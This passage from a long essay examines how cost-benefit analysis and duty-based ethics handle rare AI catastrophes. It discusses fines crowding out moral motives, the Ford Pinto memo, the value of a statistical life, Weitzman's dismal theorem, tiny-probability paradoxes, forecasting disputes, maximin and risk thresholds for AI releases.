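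In the second experiment, participants who faced a weak sanction were also more likely to say they were making a business decision and less likely to say they were making an ethical one. In a third experiment, the strength of the sanction mattered to people who saw a business decision but made little difference to those who saw an ethical one. A weak fine may therefore lead managers to consider whether compliance is profitable, while being too small to make it so. A strong fine also leads them to think about profit, but it is large enough to make compliance the more profitable choice.

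This is the best evidence that a sanction can change how someone thinks about a corporate decision, which the Haifa data can't show. However, the participants had no real factory, colleagues or shareholders, and a manager who already treats emissions as a business matter has no ethical view of them for a sanction to weaken.

Penalties seem to deter real factories from polluting. Shimshack and Ward found that plants' discharges vary with how actively regulators enforce the rules. Some plants pollute less than the law allows, and Shimshack and Ward conclude that economic incentives explain at least some of this extra caution. Discharges fluctuate, so managers who have seen the regulator punish neighbouring plants have a reason to keep a margin of safety. If they are right, that part of the caution doesn't depend on a sense of duty that a fine could weaken.

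A weak penalty can also backfire for reasons other than crowding out. Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson studied a laboratory game in which an employer offers a wage and a worker decides how much effort to give. Letting employers punish workers could reduce cooperation when the punishment was weak, but not when it was stronger. Employers who could punish offered lower wages, and many used the punishment in ways that gave workers little reason to try harder. Someone who saw only the fall in effort could easily mistake it for a loss of goodwill.

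### Paying people to accept a risk

Frey and Oberholzer-Gee studied payments to people who would bear a risk. They asked residents of Swiss communities whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby, and then whether they would accept it with compensation. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about the research, reports that the offer of money reduced acceptance from 50.8% to 24.6% in a survey of 305 residents, and from 41.0% to 27.4% in another of 206. The amount made no difference, even though offers went as high as $8,700 per person.

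Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that many residents had been willing to accept the site as a civic duty, and that offering money undermined this motive. But such an offer can also make people suspect that the site is more dangerous than they had thought. Some residents may also have refused the survey's offer in the hope of a better one.

A randomised experiment in Germany, *Does financial compensation increase the acceptance of power lines?* (2017), similarly found that offering residents personal compensation for a new power line lowered acceptance, while offering it to the community had no effect. These results could also reflect either a loss of public spirit or a new suspicion of danger. Evidence on nuclear waste is less consistent. In a later choice experiment, economic incentives reduced people's tendency to want nuclear power but refuse to have the waste near them.

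These studies suggest that offering the people in variant A $500 each for the extra risk might make them less willing to consent to it, especially if they hadn't known about the risk before. The studies don't show that the developer's own sense of duty would weaken.

### When incentives strengthen moral motives

The economists Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes reviewed 50 experiments in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (2012). They found that incentives can strengthen moral motives as well as weaken them, although weakening seems more common. In their explanation, an incentive can reveal what whoever set it thinks of others, suggest what behaviour is appropriate, or make people feel controlled. Over time it may also change what people learn to value. A fine that implies distrust could therefore affect people differently from an equal fine that expresses shared disapproval.

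Ireland's tax on plastic shopping bags is a standard example of an incentive that worked alongside a moral motive. In 2002, the government introduced a 15-cent charge along with a campaign about litter. Bag use fell by more than 90%, and carrying a plastic bag became slightly embarrassing. Experiments on conservation also suggest that a formal sanction can make people feel guiltier about failing to cooperate and more critical of others who don't.

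*Behavioral Effects of Carbon Pricing* (Eßer, 2026) provides the most recent evidence. In an online experiment in 2024, about 2,600 people in Germany chose repeatedly between a train trip and a car trip as the price of fuel rose. Some saw only the total prices, while others also saw how much of the fuel price was a charge for carbon emissions. On average, showing the carbon charge reduced demand for fuel by more than the higher price alone would explain, apparently because it reminded people of the harm.

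In some subgroups the carbon charge had the opposite effect. Eßer attributes this partly to crowding out and partly to moral licensing, in which people treat a good deed as permission to do something harmful. Some drivers seemed to think that paying the charge made up for their emissions. Explaining how carbon pricing works reduced the problem. A regulator that imposes a charge on dangerous AI should therefore make clear that paying it doesn't make the danger acceptable.

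Crowding out still occurs in some settings. Chao (2017) found in *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving* that offering donors a thank-you gift could reduce donations, apparently because the gift drew their attention away from their reasons for giving. Other researchers replicated the result in 2024. In Chao's field experiment, the effect came mainly from people who had given more the year before, which suggests that those who care most have the most motivation to lose.

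### How far the findings apply to AI developers

None of the experiments above involved AI developers, so applying their results here requires some judgement about what motivates AI companies. A fine can crowd out a moral motive only where one exists, so the danger is greatest where engineers and managers take precautions because they think they owe them to other people, and smallest where the company already treats safety as a cost. A moral commitment can also weaken without a fine, as when competition led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause.

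California's SB 53 looks somewhat like the weak sanctions in these experiments, since its fine per violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the developers with the main duties. If managers came to see the fine as a price, the law could do more harm than good. But the law's disclosure rules also expose a developer to criticism from customers and staff. The Haifa results don't justify removing the fine. A larger fine, or the power to suspend a release after repeated violations, would strengthen the sanction without giving up deterrence.

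Weil's proposal carries less risk of this kind, because the payments could be enormous. A developer that faced $10 billion in punitive damages might think about safety entirely in business terms and still take more care than one that relied on conscience. But such a developer would have little reason to take a precaution if no court could detect its absence.

The experiments also provide very little evidence about cost-benefit analysis by governments. They tested fines and payments, whereas an agency that values lives at $10 million each may never charge anyone. If its analysis supports the safeguard in variant B, the agency orders the developer to install it, and that order could have the same wording if the agency had reasoned from rights. Any crowding out would have to happen among the officials, whom these studies did not observe.

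### How jurors judge a company that calculates

People may condemn a company for weighing the cost of a precaution against the deaths it would prevent. The economist Kip Viscusi tested this in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000). He gave almost 500 jury-eligible people descriptions of accidents that a company could have prevented with a safer design. In some versions, the company had done a cost-benefit analysis before rejecting the safer design.

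Mock jurors tended to punish a company more if it had done a cost-benefit analysis. They also awarded higher punitive damages when the company had placed a higher value on life. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, meaning that jurors started from the company's figure and adjusted upward. A company that used $10 million per life would install more safeguards than one that used $1 million, yet it could expect a heavier penalty for the ones it left out.

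Viscusi thinks the jurors were punishing responsible behaviour. A company can hardly apply the Hand formula without analysing costs and risks in this way. The jurors' decision is partly defensible, because punitive damages are meant for people who consciously disregard a danger to others, and a written analysis shows that the company knew about the danger and accepted it. But a company that never investigated the danger has no such document, and it may have been more careless.

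Viscusi's respondents read short summaries and answered alone, while real jurors hear evidence from both sides and deliberate. Exxon also helped fund the wider research project on punitive damages that included the study, and in 2008 the US Supreme Court declined to rely on that research because of the funding. Still, at least one real jury reacted similarly. In 1999, lawyers for six people burned in a General Motors car showed a Los Angeles jury a 1973 memorandum in which an engineer calculated that deaths from fuel fires cost the company about $2.40 per car. The jury awarded $4.9 billion, which the judge later reduced to about $1.2 billion.

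### The Ford Pinto memorandum

Public hostility to this kind of calculation owes a great deal to the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. In 1977, the magazine *Mother Jones* drew attention to a Ford memorandum that compared the cost of preventing fuel fires with the value of the lives saved:

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
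|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| Total benefit | | | $49.5 million |
| Vehicles to modify | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

In the popular account, Ford worked out that paying damages to burned Pinto drivers would be cheaper than spending $11 a car to protect them, so it left the car unchanged.

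The legal scholar Gary Schwartz corrected this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford wrote the memorandum for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety agency, to argue against a proposed regulation. The figures covered all the cars and light trucks sold in the United States in a year, not only Pintos, and concerned fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions. The $200,000 was the agency's own estimate of what a death cost society, and none of the figures had to do with what Ford might pay in court.

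The memorandum also played no part in the most famous Pinto verdict, because the judge had excluded it from evidence. Richard Grimshaw was 13 when he was severely burned in a Pinto, and in 1978 a California jury awarded him $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

Schwartz doesn't clear Ford of blame. The jury heard evidence that Ford knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable and left out inexpensive improvements to save money. Ford did trade safety against cost in designing the Pinto, but not in the memorandum.

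The memorandum's result depended on the low value it gave to a death. At today's value of a statistical life, $10 million, the 180 lives alone would be worth $1.8 billion, while the modifications would cost about $1 billion after adjusting for inflation. A present-day cost-benefit analysis would therefore have supported the regulation. Someone who objects that the memorandum put too low a price on life should want a better analysis, while someone who objects to any price would also object to an analysis that favoured the safer design.

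### The incentive not to write it down

Company lawyers can conclude from these cases that a written calculation is dangerous evidence. A company can then avoid making one, describe a risk as "low" without giving a figure, or have its lawyers commission the analysis in the hope that legal privilege will keep it from a jury. In 2014, American regulators published a 2008 training presentation in which General Motors told employees to avoid words such as "defect" and "deathtrap" in their reports.

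Suppose the developer in variant A writes down the calculation by which the safeguard fails the cost-benefit test. After an accident, this document would look worse than the Pinto memorandum because, unlike that memorandum, it would be about the product that killed people. The developer would be safer in court if it had recorded only that the remaining risk was acceptable. But then nobody could check the probability it had assumed, and if that figure was too low, the safeguard might be worth its cost. The developer's own managers might also decide less carefully if they never had to put a number on the danger.

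Mandatory documentation reduces this incentive. For developers that sign the EU's code of practice, a missing risk analysis would itself be a breach. A requirement for safety cases would do the same for every developer it covered. Under either, developers could still use vague language where the rules permit it, and documents written for a regulator can still reach a jury.

Legislators could go further and bar juries from awarding punitive damages merely because a company had estimated a risk or put a value on the lives at stake. Victims would still need the right to use the estimate as proof of what the company knew. Otherwise a developer could calculate that a safeguard was necessary, leave it out, and hide the calculation from the people it injured.

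## How does cost-benefit analysis treat rare catastrophes of unknown probability?

A developer or regulator that writes down its calculation needs a value for the lives at stake and a probability for the accident. Both are hard to find for a rare catastrophe, because economists have estimated the value of a statistical life (VSL) only for small risks and nobody has a record of how often AI systems cause mass deaths.

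### Stretching the value of a statistical life

Jones values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000, which is more than a year's output per person in the United States (about $85,000). People could pay that over several years, so the sum isn't absurd. But multiplying the same $10 million value of a statistical life by larger risks gives $1 million for a 10% risk and $10 million for certain death, which hardly anyone could pay.

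The VSL conflates how much a person would pay to be rid of a risk with how much she would need to be paid to accept it. The two amounts are nearly equal for small risks. They diverge for large ones because her wealth limits what she can pay but not what she can demand. In *How to value a person's life*, the philosopher John Broome (2022) explains that her demands rise faster than the risk because the more likely she is to die, the less likely she is to spend the money, and so the less each dollar is worth to her.

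The answers diverge quickly under a utility function from *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009). In the table, the woman's VSL is 100 times her consumption, γ is 2, and every figure is a percentage of her consumption.

| Risk of death | VSL multiplied by the risk | Most she would pay to remove it | Least she would accept to bear it |
|---|---|---|---|
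| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.99% | 1.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 9.1% | 11.1% |
| 1 in 200 | 50% | 33% | 101% |
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 50% | No sum is enough |
| Certain death | 10,000% | 99% | No sum is enough |

No sum is enough at 1 in 100 because, with these values, even infinite wealth would raise her well-being by only 1%, which can't make up for a 1% chance of losing all her well-being. A different utility function would change the exact cut-off but not the pattern.

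The VSL therefore works well enough in the safeguard example, where each person faces a risk of 1 in 10,000, but badly for someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone. People would pay a large but finite sum to avoid that risk, but there may be no finite sum they would accept for bearing it. What they would accept seems the right measure when a company imposes the risk on strangers, since asking what they would pay assumes that they have to buy their safety from the company.

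Broome (1978) had made a more radical objection decades earlier in *Trying to Value a Life*. No finite sum compensates a person for her own immediate death, so a project that is certain to kill a known person has an infinite cost under a test based on compensation. Economists avoid this result by pricing the risk before anyone knows who will die. Broome imagines that a computer has put the victims' names in a sealed box. The project may pass the test if the box stays shut, but it fails by an infinite margin if officials open it. He thinks the method takes unfair advantage of people's ignorance. He also supposes that people ignore a 1 in 10 million chance of death and ask for no compensation. In that case, a government could kill five people at random in a country of 50 million and record no cost.

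Broome concluded that money is the wrong measure of a life's value, not that a life is infinitely valuable. His argument is strongest when someone is certain to die but nobody knows who. In the safeguard example, probably nobody will die. His later proposal suits that case better: estimate how much well-being a death would destroy, then multiply by the probability. This treats a 1% risk as exactly a hundredth as bad as certain death, but it requires analysts to compare one person's well-being with another's, which willingness to pay was supposed to make unnecessary.

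### The dismal theorem

Multiplying by the probability requires knowing it. Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, asked what happens to cost-benefit analysis when people have to estimate the chance of extreme outcomes from limited experience. His answer, which he called the dismal theorem, has five steps:

1. Future consumption is uncertain. Suppose that its growth follows a bell curve with a known average but an unknown spread.
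2. People estimate the spread from past data. Extreme events are rare, so no finite record can rule out a spread much wider than the record suggests.
3. Averaging over all the possible spreads produces a fat tail, in which extreme outcomes become rarer so slowly that they can dominate the average.
4. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people the poorer they are. Under the utility functions economists commonly use, its value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.
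5. The expected value of that extra unit is the sum of its value in each outcome multiplied by the outcome's probability. In the fat tail, the values rise faster than the probabilities fall, so the sum is infinite.

Suppose that each step down halves consumption, and that the probability of falling *s* steps is proportional to 1/*s*³. If γ is 2, each step makes an extra unit of consumption four times as valuable. An outcome 20 steps down is only 8 times less likely than one 10 steps down, but an extra unit is worth about a million times more there. More data would make the probabilities fall faster, but the value of an extra unit would still eventually rise faster than they fall, so its expected value is infinite. If γ is above 1, expected well-being is minus infinity, so the expected loss is infinite too.

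Weitzman didn't think society should spend an infinite amount. He got a finite answer by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which everyone dies, and tying it to the value of civilisation, which is like the value of a statistical life (VSL) but on a larger scale. The answer therefore depends on how much civilisation is worth, which nobody knows. If it is worth 1,000 times consumption per person, society should be willing to give up about 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe, compared with 33% if it is worth 100 times.

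Weitzman called his result a "generalized precautionary principle" and said it has to be applied case by case. The principle matters less for asteroids, because astronomers know their orbits and how often they have hit the Earth. He included "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen dangers that might be comparable to climate change. In 2009 he considered climate change the most worrying of these, though he said this was based on little more than raw intuition. By his criterion, AI now looks more like climate change than like asteroids, because there is little past experience to limit estimates of the risk.

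### What a limit on losses does

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem needs special conditions. In a discussion draft, Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, points out that a fat tail isn't sufficient. The tail has to be very fat, or people have to be very averse to risk. In his simplified version, the probability of consumption near some very low level *c* is proportional to *c* raised to the power *k*, where a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is then infinite only if

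γ ≥ 1 + *k*.

To estimate *k*, he examined falls in output over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He settled on about 3, so γ would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find. But the most extreme falls gave values nearer 2.3, and the data include national disasters but no global one. They are good evidence about wars and depressions, but they can't be used to establish how likely an unprecedented event is, which was Weitzman's original difficulty.

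Nordhaus also objects to the utility function because it treats zero consumption as infinitely bad. This implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid, however small the chance that it will hit. No society behaves like this, so he would treat the loss as enormous but finite.

Losses from AI have a limit of this kind if only people alive today count, because the most they could lose is their lives, worth $80 quadrillion in total at a VSL of $10 million. The result is then no longer infinite, but as Weitzman warned, it may still depend almost entirely on where the analyst sets the limit. Counting future generations would raise that limit by many orders of magnitude.

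Nordhaus's most useful point for policy is that the theorem doesn't include any policies. It concerns how bad the future might be, whereas a cost-benefit test concerns how much a measure would improve it. The worst asteroids make no difference to what society should do about asteroids if no available measure could stop them. Similarly, the severity of an AI catastrophe doesn't justify a safety programme that wouldn't prevent one. In the published article, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), Nordhaus finds no universal rule for when benefit-cost analysis applies.

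### Several catastrophes at once

Governments face the risks of AI, pandemics and nuclear war at the same time, and a measure that passes a cost-benefit test on its own may fail when assessed alongside measures against the other risks. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) gives an example with two disasters that are certain to happen, each of which would halve future consumption. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and in the future.

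| Policy | Most that society would pay | Cost | Resulting welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | – | – | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | 40% | 35% | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 60% | About 58% | −4.73 |

Each measure is worth more than it costs, yet society does best by preventing only one disaster. After paying for the first measure, people are poorer and feel any further sacrifice more, so they would give up only a third of what remains to prevent the second disaster. Dealing with the worst catastrophe first and then considering the others can also fail. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three catastrophes in which the best policy is to prevent the second and third but not the first, even though preventing the first has by far the largest surplus of benefit over cost.

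The costs of other potential catastrophes matter only when evaluating measures that are large relative to the economy. A $2 billion safeguard is small enough to evaluate on its own, but a plan to spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety should be evaluated alongside the costs of pandemics and nuclear war.

Other dangers also raise or lower the value of each measure, depending on what they destroy. In the two-disaster example, society would pay only 33% to prevent one disaster if the other didn't exist. The threat of the second disaster raises that figure because further losses would make future consumption more valuable. A danger that kills people can have the opposite effect. If a pandemic has a 10% chance of killing everyone anyway, preventing an AI catastrophe saves fewer years of life on average. Jones suggests accounting for such risks by giving the future less weight, and expects his results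 to change little if the risks are small.

### Very small probabilities of very large harms

Even when the loss is finite and its probability is known, the expected loss may be a poor guide. Häggström considers an AI model with a one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected number of deaths is 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is $80 billion. He takes this figure very seriously but declines to rule out the release on that basis alone, because multiplying a tiny probability by a vast harm is a disputed procedure.

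The dispute becomes harder to avoid when the analysis includes future people. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives raises the expected deaths from 8,000 to 10 billion. His estimates for a future in space are so large that even a probability of 1 in a million trillion trillion would mean trillions of expected deaths. Anyone who took these figures literally could hardly justify everyday acts such as crossing the street.

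Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2024), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show that every way of weighing tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes has implications that are hard to accept. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then to exchange that for one that gives a hundred years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each exchange looks sensible. After 50,000 of them, the person holds a ticket for an unimaginably long life that has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working.

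Someone who accepts every exchange is reckless, because she gives up a sure good for almost no chance of a greater one. Maximizing ordinary expected value is reckless in this sense. If she stops somewhere, she is timid, because she refuses an enormously larger prize to avoid a very slight fall in her chances. The only other option is to approve of each exchange but not of the whole series, which makes her preferences inconsistent.

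In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton (2019) accepts a form of timidity, arguing that people should treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. This matches how most people respond to bizarre threats, but it makes the choice of cut-off crucial. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring anything less likely than 1 in 10,000. By that standard, the safeguard in variant B would count as eliminating the danger because it leaves a chance of only 1 in 20,000, even though half of the expected deaths would remain.

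A cut-off also lets small risks accumulate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. A regulator who ignores small probabilities therefore needs to apply the cut-off to the combined risk of all releases.

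These puzzles bear less on the total risk from AI than critics sometimes suggest, because ordinary decision theory is enough to justify worrying about a 1% or 5% chance of death. They matter more for single measures, such as a research grant that might lower the risk by one part in a billion. Even there, acting on small probabilities is often reasonable. Wearing a seat belt on one journey changes a driver's chance of death very little, but the benefit is plain across millions of journeys. This reasoning doesn't extend to a grant that either prevents the only AI catastrophe there could ever be or achieves nothing, because there are no repeated cases to average over.

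### Are the estimates good enough to use?

Cost-benefit analysis multiplies the harm of a catastrophe by its probability, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters have no reliable way to estimate the probability of extinction by AI. Insurers can estimate the probability of car accidents by counting past ones, and astronomers can derive the probability of an asteroid impact from a tested theory. AI has caused no past extinctions to count, and no comparable theory of AI exists, so forecasters must rely on personal judgement. Those with good records earned them on questions that resolved within months or years, which is weak evidence of good judgement about unique events decades away. Their errors on very unlikely events would also take far too long to detect.

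Forecasts of AI catastrophe differ widely, which supports much of this criticism. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on earlier questions) put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median specialist put it at 3%. Months of discussion and incentives to persuade one another barely narrowed the gap. In 2025, Häggström put the current risk well into double-digit percentages, at least 26 times the superforecasters' figure.

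By 2025, the institute could check the tournament's short-term questions, and it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust confident predictions of slow progress, but it doesn't show who is right about extinction. Participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear relationship with their estimates of long-term risk.

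The disagreement is large enough to change whether safety spending is justified. In the corrected version of Jones's model, the spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%. The superforecasters' estimate is well below that threshold and Häggström's is well above it, though the estimates cover different periods.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should choose policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates of extinction risk. Better defences against cyberattacks, for example, would be useful even if that risk were negligible. This is good advice where such policies exist. But a long pause in AI development makes sense only if the danger is substantial, and a government has to decide whether to impose one even if it refuses to estimate the danger.

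Weitzman gives a further reply by objecting to the treatment of small, imprecise probabilities as zero. In his model, being less sure about the tail increases the expected loss, because the possibility that the danger is much greater than expected outweighs the possibility that it is much smaller. Unreliable estimates are then a reason for more caution. But this argument depends on the losses being open-ended. When the number of deaths is fixed, as in variant B, the expected loss depends only on the average of the plausible probabilities, so uncertainty around that average doesn't increase it.

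### Deciding without a probability

Break-even analysis can deal with an unknown accident probability as well as with unknown effectiveness. The $2 billion safeguard halves the danger, so the probability at which it breaks even depends on the number of deaths:

| People killed by the accident | Break-even probability of the accident |
|---|---|
| 100,000 (variant A) | 1 in 250 |
| 10 million (variant B) | 1 in 25,000 |
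| 8 billion | 1 in 20 million |

People who disagree about the exact probability may still agree that it is above or below the break-even figure. But the larger the imagined catastrophe, the lower that figure becomes, and for human extinction it is so low that almost any safeguard would pass. The method is most informative when analysts also ask for evidence that the safeguard would halve the danger, because otherwise people can make a safeguard pass by describing a worse disaster.

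A more drastic alternative is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Maximin ignores probabilities, so a safeguard that makes a disaster less likely without ruling it out counts for nothing. In variant B, the worst outcome is 10 million deaths without the safeguard, and 10 million deaths plus a $2 billion bill with it. If the developer is going to release the system anyway, following maximin means leaving the safeguard out. If the developer could also choose not to release the system, following maximin would in practice mean making that choice, because it rules out the disaster.

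Maximin is one way of making the precautionary principle exact. In its usual form, that principle holds that regulators may act against a serious danger before science has established it. Critics object that a strict version would forbid everything, including precautions, because almost any action could lead to disaster. Stephen Gardiner (2006), in *A Core Precautionary Principle*, answers them by limiting when the principle applies. He borrows three conditions from John Rawls:

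- Decision-makers have no reliable information about the probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have outcomes they can't accept.

Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic, which excludes fantasies but reintroduces a rough judgement of likelihood.

For advanced AI, the condition about gains is the hardest to meet. A company's profits may be minor compared with the survival of the people it endangers, but cures for major diseases are not. For someone who will die without a new treatment, the cautious option doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum. Bostrom's comparison with surgery relies on this point.

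In *Maximin*, Cass Sunstein (2020) considers the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. He thinks it is usually a terrible basis for regulation because it sacrifices too much to avoid remote dangers. He finds it attractive when ordinary cost-benefit analysis would also favour eliminating the worst case, either because that case is fairly likely or because it is bad enough to outweigh its low probability. He thinks the rule may also make sense when the probability distribution has a fat tail or when nobody can assign probabilities. In these two situations, he hesitates if eliminating the danger would be very expensive or would give up very large benefits. New technologies may bring extraordinary benefits of low or unknown probability, which he calls "miracles", and a regulator who considers only the worst case ignores them.

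Both sets of conditions fit a delay better than a permanent ban. If a developer could rule out a catastrophic failure by testing a system for another year, most of the benefits would still arrive, a year late. The 400 patients who might die in the meantime still matter, but a regulator could weigh their deaths against the danger without deciding whether to give up the technology altogether.

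## How do duty-based views treat rare catastrophes of unknown probability?

Unknown probabilities are a problem even for a duty not to kill, which doesn't require anyone to multiply probabilities by harms. A developer deciding whether to release a system doesn't know whether it will kill anyone. Before the duty can guide that decision, somebody has to say how likely a death must be for the duty to apply.

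### When permitted risks add up

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, examines duties that hold whatever the consequences. He finds three possible answers, each with a serious drawback:

- The duty applies whenever there is any chance of breaking it. Like the right against every risk that Nozick considered, it would forbid nearly everything. A court that must never punish an innocent person could never convict anyone.
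- The duty applies only to acts that are certain to break it. Hardly anything is certain, so the duty almost never matters.
- The duty applies once the probability passes a threshold. Two permitted acts can then add up to a forbidden one.

The best-known example of the threshold problem is in Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people. The only way to save either group is to shoot the skier who threatens it. The moral theory they consider requires killing a deliberate attacker in defence of others, but absolutely forbids killing an innocent person. Nobody can tell whether either skier knows he will set off an avalanche.

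Suppose the theory permits shooting a skier if the chance that he is innocent is below 10%, and that two skiers each have an independent 9% chance of being innocent. The theory permits each shot, but the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%, so it forbids shooting both. Judging each shot separately removes the contradiction, but Jackson and Smith then imagine a marksman who could kill both skiers with one bullet. It would be odd if the theory permitted him to kill them with two bullets but not with one.

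Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, reply that a threshold avoids the paradox if the duty rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to being shot on the grounds that there is a 9% chance he is innocent, and shooting the other skier doesn't make that objection stronger. Neither skier can base his objection on the 17% chance that at least one of them is innocent, because that risk belongs to the pair.

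This works for the skiers because each shot endangers a different person. Huemer points out that it fails when several acts endanger the same person, because her total risk can then pass the threshold. He thinks such cases are rarer, but they are normal for AI catastrophes, since every release that could kill everyone endangers the same 8 billion people.

Huemer also shows that a limit on each individual's risk can favour mass killing. Suppose the limit is 10% and a soldier can end a war in two ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or he can fire a nuclear missile at one of ten cities chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants. The limit forbids the shot but not the missile, since each inhabitant's risk is exactly 10%.

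Another reply keeps the priority of serious harms but gives up the fixed threshold. Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, argue that someone who would save a life rather than prevent any number of headaches can still use ordinary expected utility theory, which weights each outcome's value by its probability. One way is to cap the total value of the lesser good. If preventing any number of headaches never counts for more than a thousandth of saving a life, then saving a life always comes first when the rescue is sure to work, but preventing enough headaches can outweigh a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving a life.

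A ceiling of this kind would stop a developer from justifying a substantial risk of death by citing convenience for a billion users. It gives less guidance when the benefits include cures, because lives are then at stake on both sides. Small risks can still accumulate. Lazar notes in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* that people may drive to the shop for popcorn despite a slight chance of killing someone, but if enough people do this for long enough, one of them is sure to kill someone.

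Huemer would give up absolute duties. If breaking a duty for certain has a large but finite weight W, then a probability p of breaking it has weight p × W. Two equal risks count twice as much as one, so there is no probability threshold to cause a paradox. Threshold deontologists who multiply expected harm by a fixed factor already reason this way. But the method needs a value for p, just as cost-benefit analysis does.

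### A risk limit for AI releases

Scott Aaronson's 2% limit on the risk of extinction is a threshold of the third kind. He calls a person's limit their "Faust parameter", after the scholar who bargained with the devil. According to Häggström, Aaronson reasons that humanity faces other dangers even without advanced AI, and that the hope of AI saving people from them is worth a 2% risk. Häggström declines to name his own parameter but says it is far below the present risk.

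If the 2% limit applied to each release separately, it would allow a 51% chance of catastrophe over 35 releases (1 − 0.98³⁵). To keep the total at 2%, each release could carry a risk of about 1 in 1,700.

The calculation assumes that the risks are independent. If there is instead a 2% chance that the whole method of building these systems leads to disaster, and every release is otherwise safe, then the total risk over 35 releases is 2%. The risks are probably partly correlated, though later systems will also be more capable, so the risk per release may grow.

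A limit on total risk has to cover every developer, which Huemer would object to. He considers a jury that may convict only if the total risk of punishing an innocent person, including the risks taken by earlier juries, stays below a limit. The standard of proof would rise with every trial until no jury could convict. It seems equally unfair to forbid a careful developer's release because careless rivals have already brought the total risk up to the limit.

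The objection is weaker for AI than for juries, because each trial endangers a different defendant, while many AI releases can endanger the same people. Shared limits are normal in such cases. Radiation rules, for example, cap the total dose that a worker may receive in a year. A government could divide a total risk allowance among developers, which would also stop a company from splitting one dangerous release into ten smaller ones that each fall within the limit. Someone would still have to choose the total, and a Faust parameter can't settle it. The parameter measures the risk one person would accept, and a person's willingness to run a risk doesn't entitle her to impose it on others.

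A bare threshold also provides no basis for choosing the less harmful of two forbidden acts, as D'Alessandro (2024) points out in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, a paper on which moral rules would make AI systems safe. If a government had to choose between a release with a 3% risk of extinction and one with a 30% risk, and both exceeded its threshold, it would need a further principle to prefer the safer one.

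### Measuring one person's complaint

Contractualists start from the objections that individuals could make. Suikkanen explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that the philosopher T. M. Scanlon lets a person object to a principle only because of how it affects her, not because of its combined effect on many people. The aim is to protect individuals from being sacrificed for the general good. Roughly, a person cannot reasonably reject a principle because it burdens her if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

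Risk makes this comparison ambiguous because complaints can be assessed ex ante or ex post. An ex ante complaint depends on a person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, so a small chance of death gives her a small complaint. An ex post complaint depends on what actually happens, so anyone who dies has a complaint about losing her life, however unlikely her death was.

In "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with an example. A virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 will die if all of them receive it. An ex post contractualist must reject the second vaccine, because losing a life is worse than losing the use of a leg. Yet it looks like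 the better choice for each child, and Frick concludes that a doctor could justify it to every child.

The safeguard example gives very different complaints depending on the measure. The table shows the size of one person's complaint against leaving the safeguard out:

| Measure of the complaint | Variant A | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante, if the victims could be anyone on Earth | 6 in 10 billion chance of death | 6 in 100 million chance of death |
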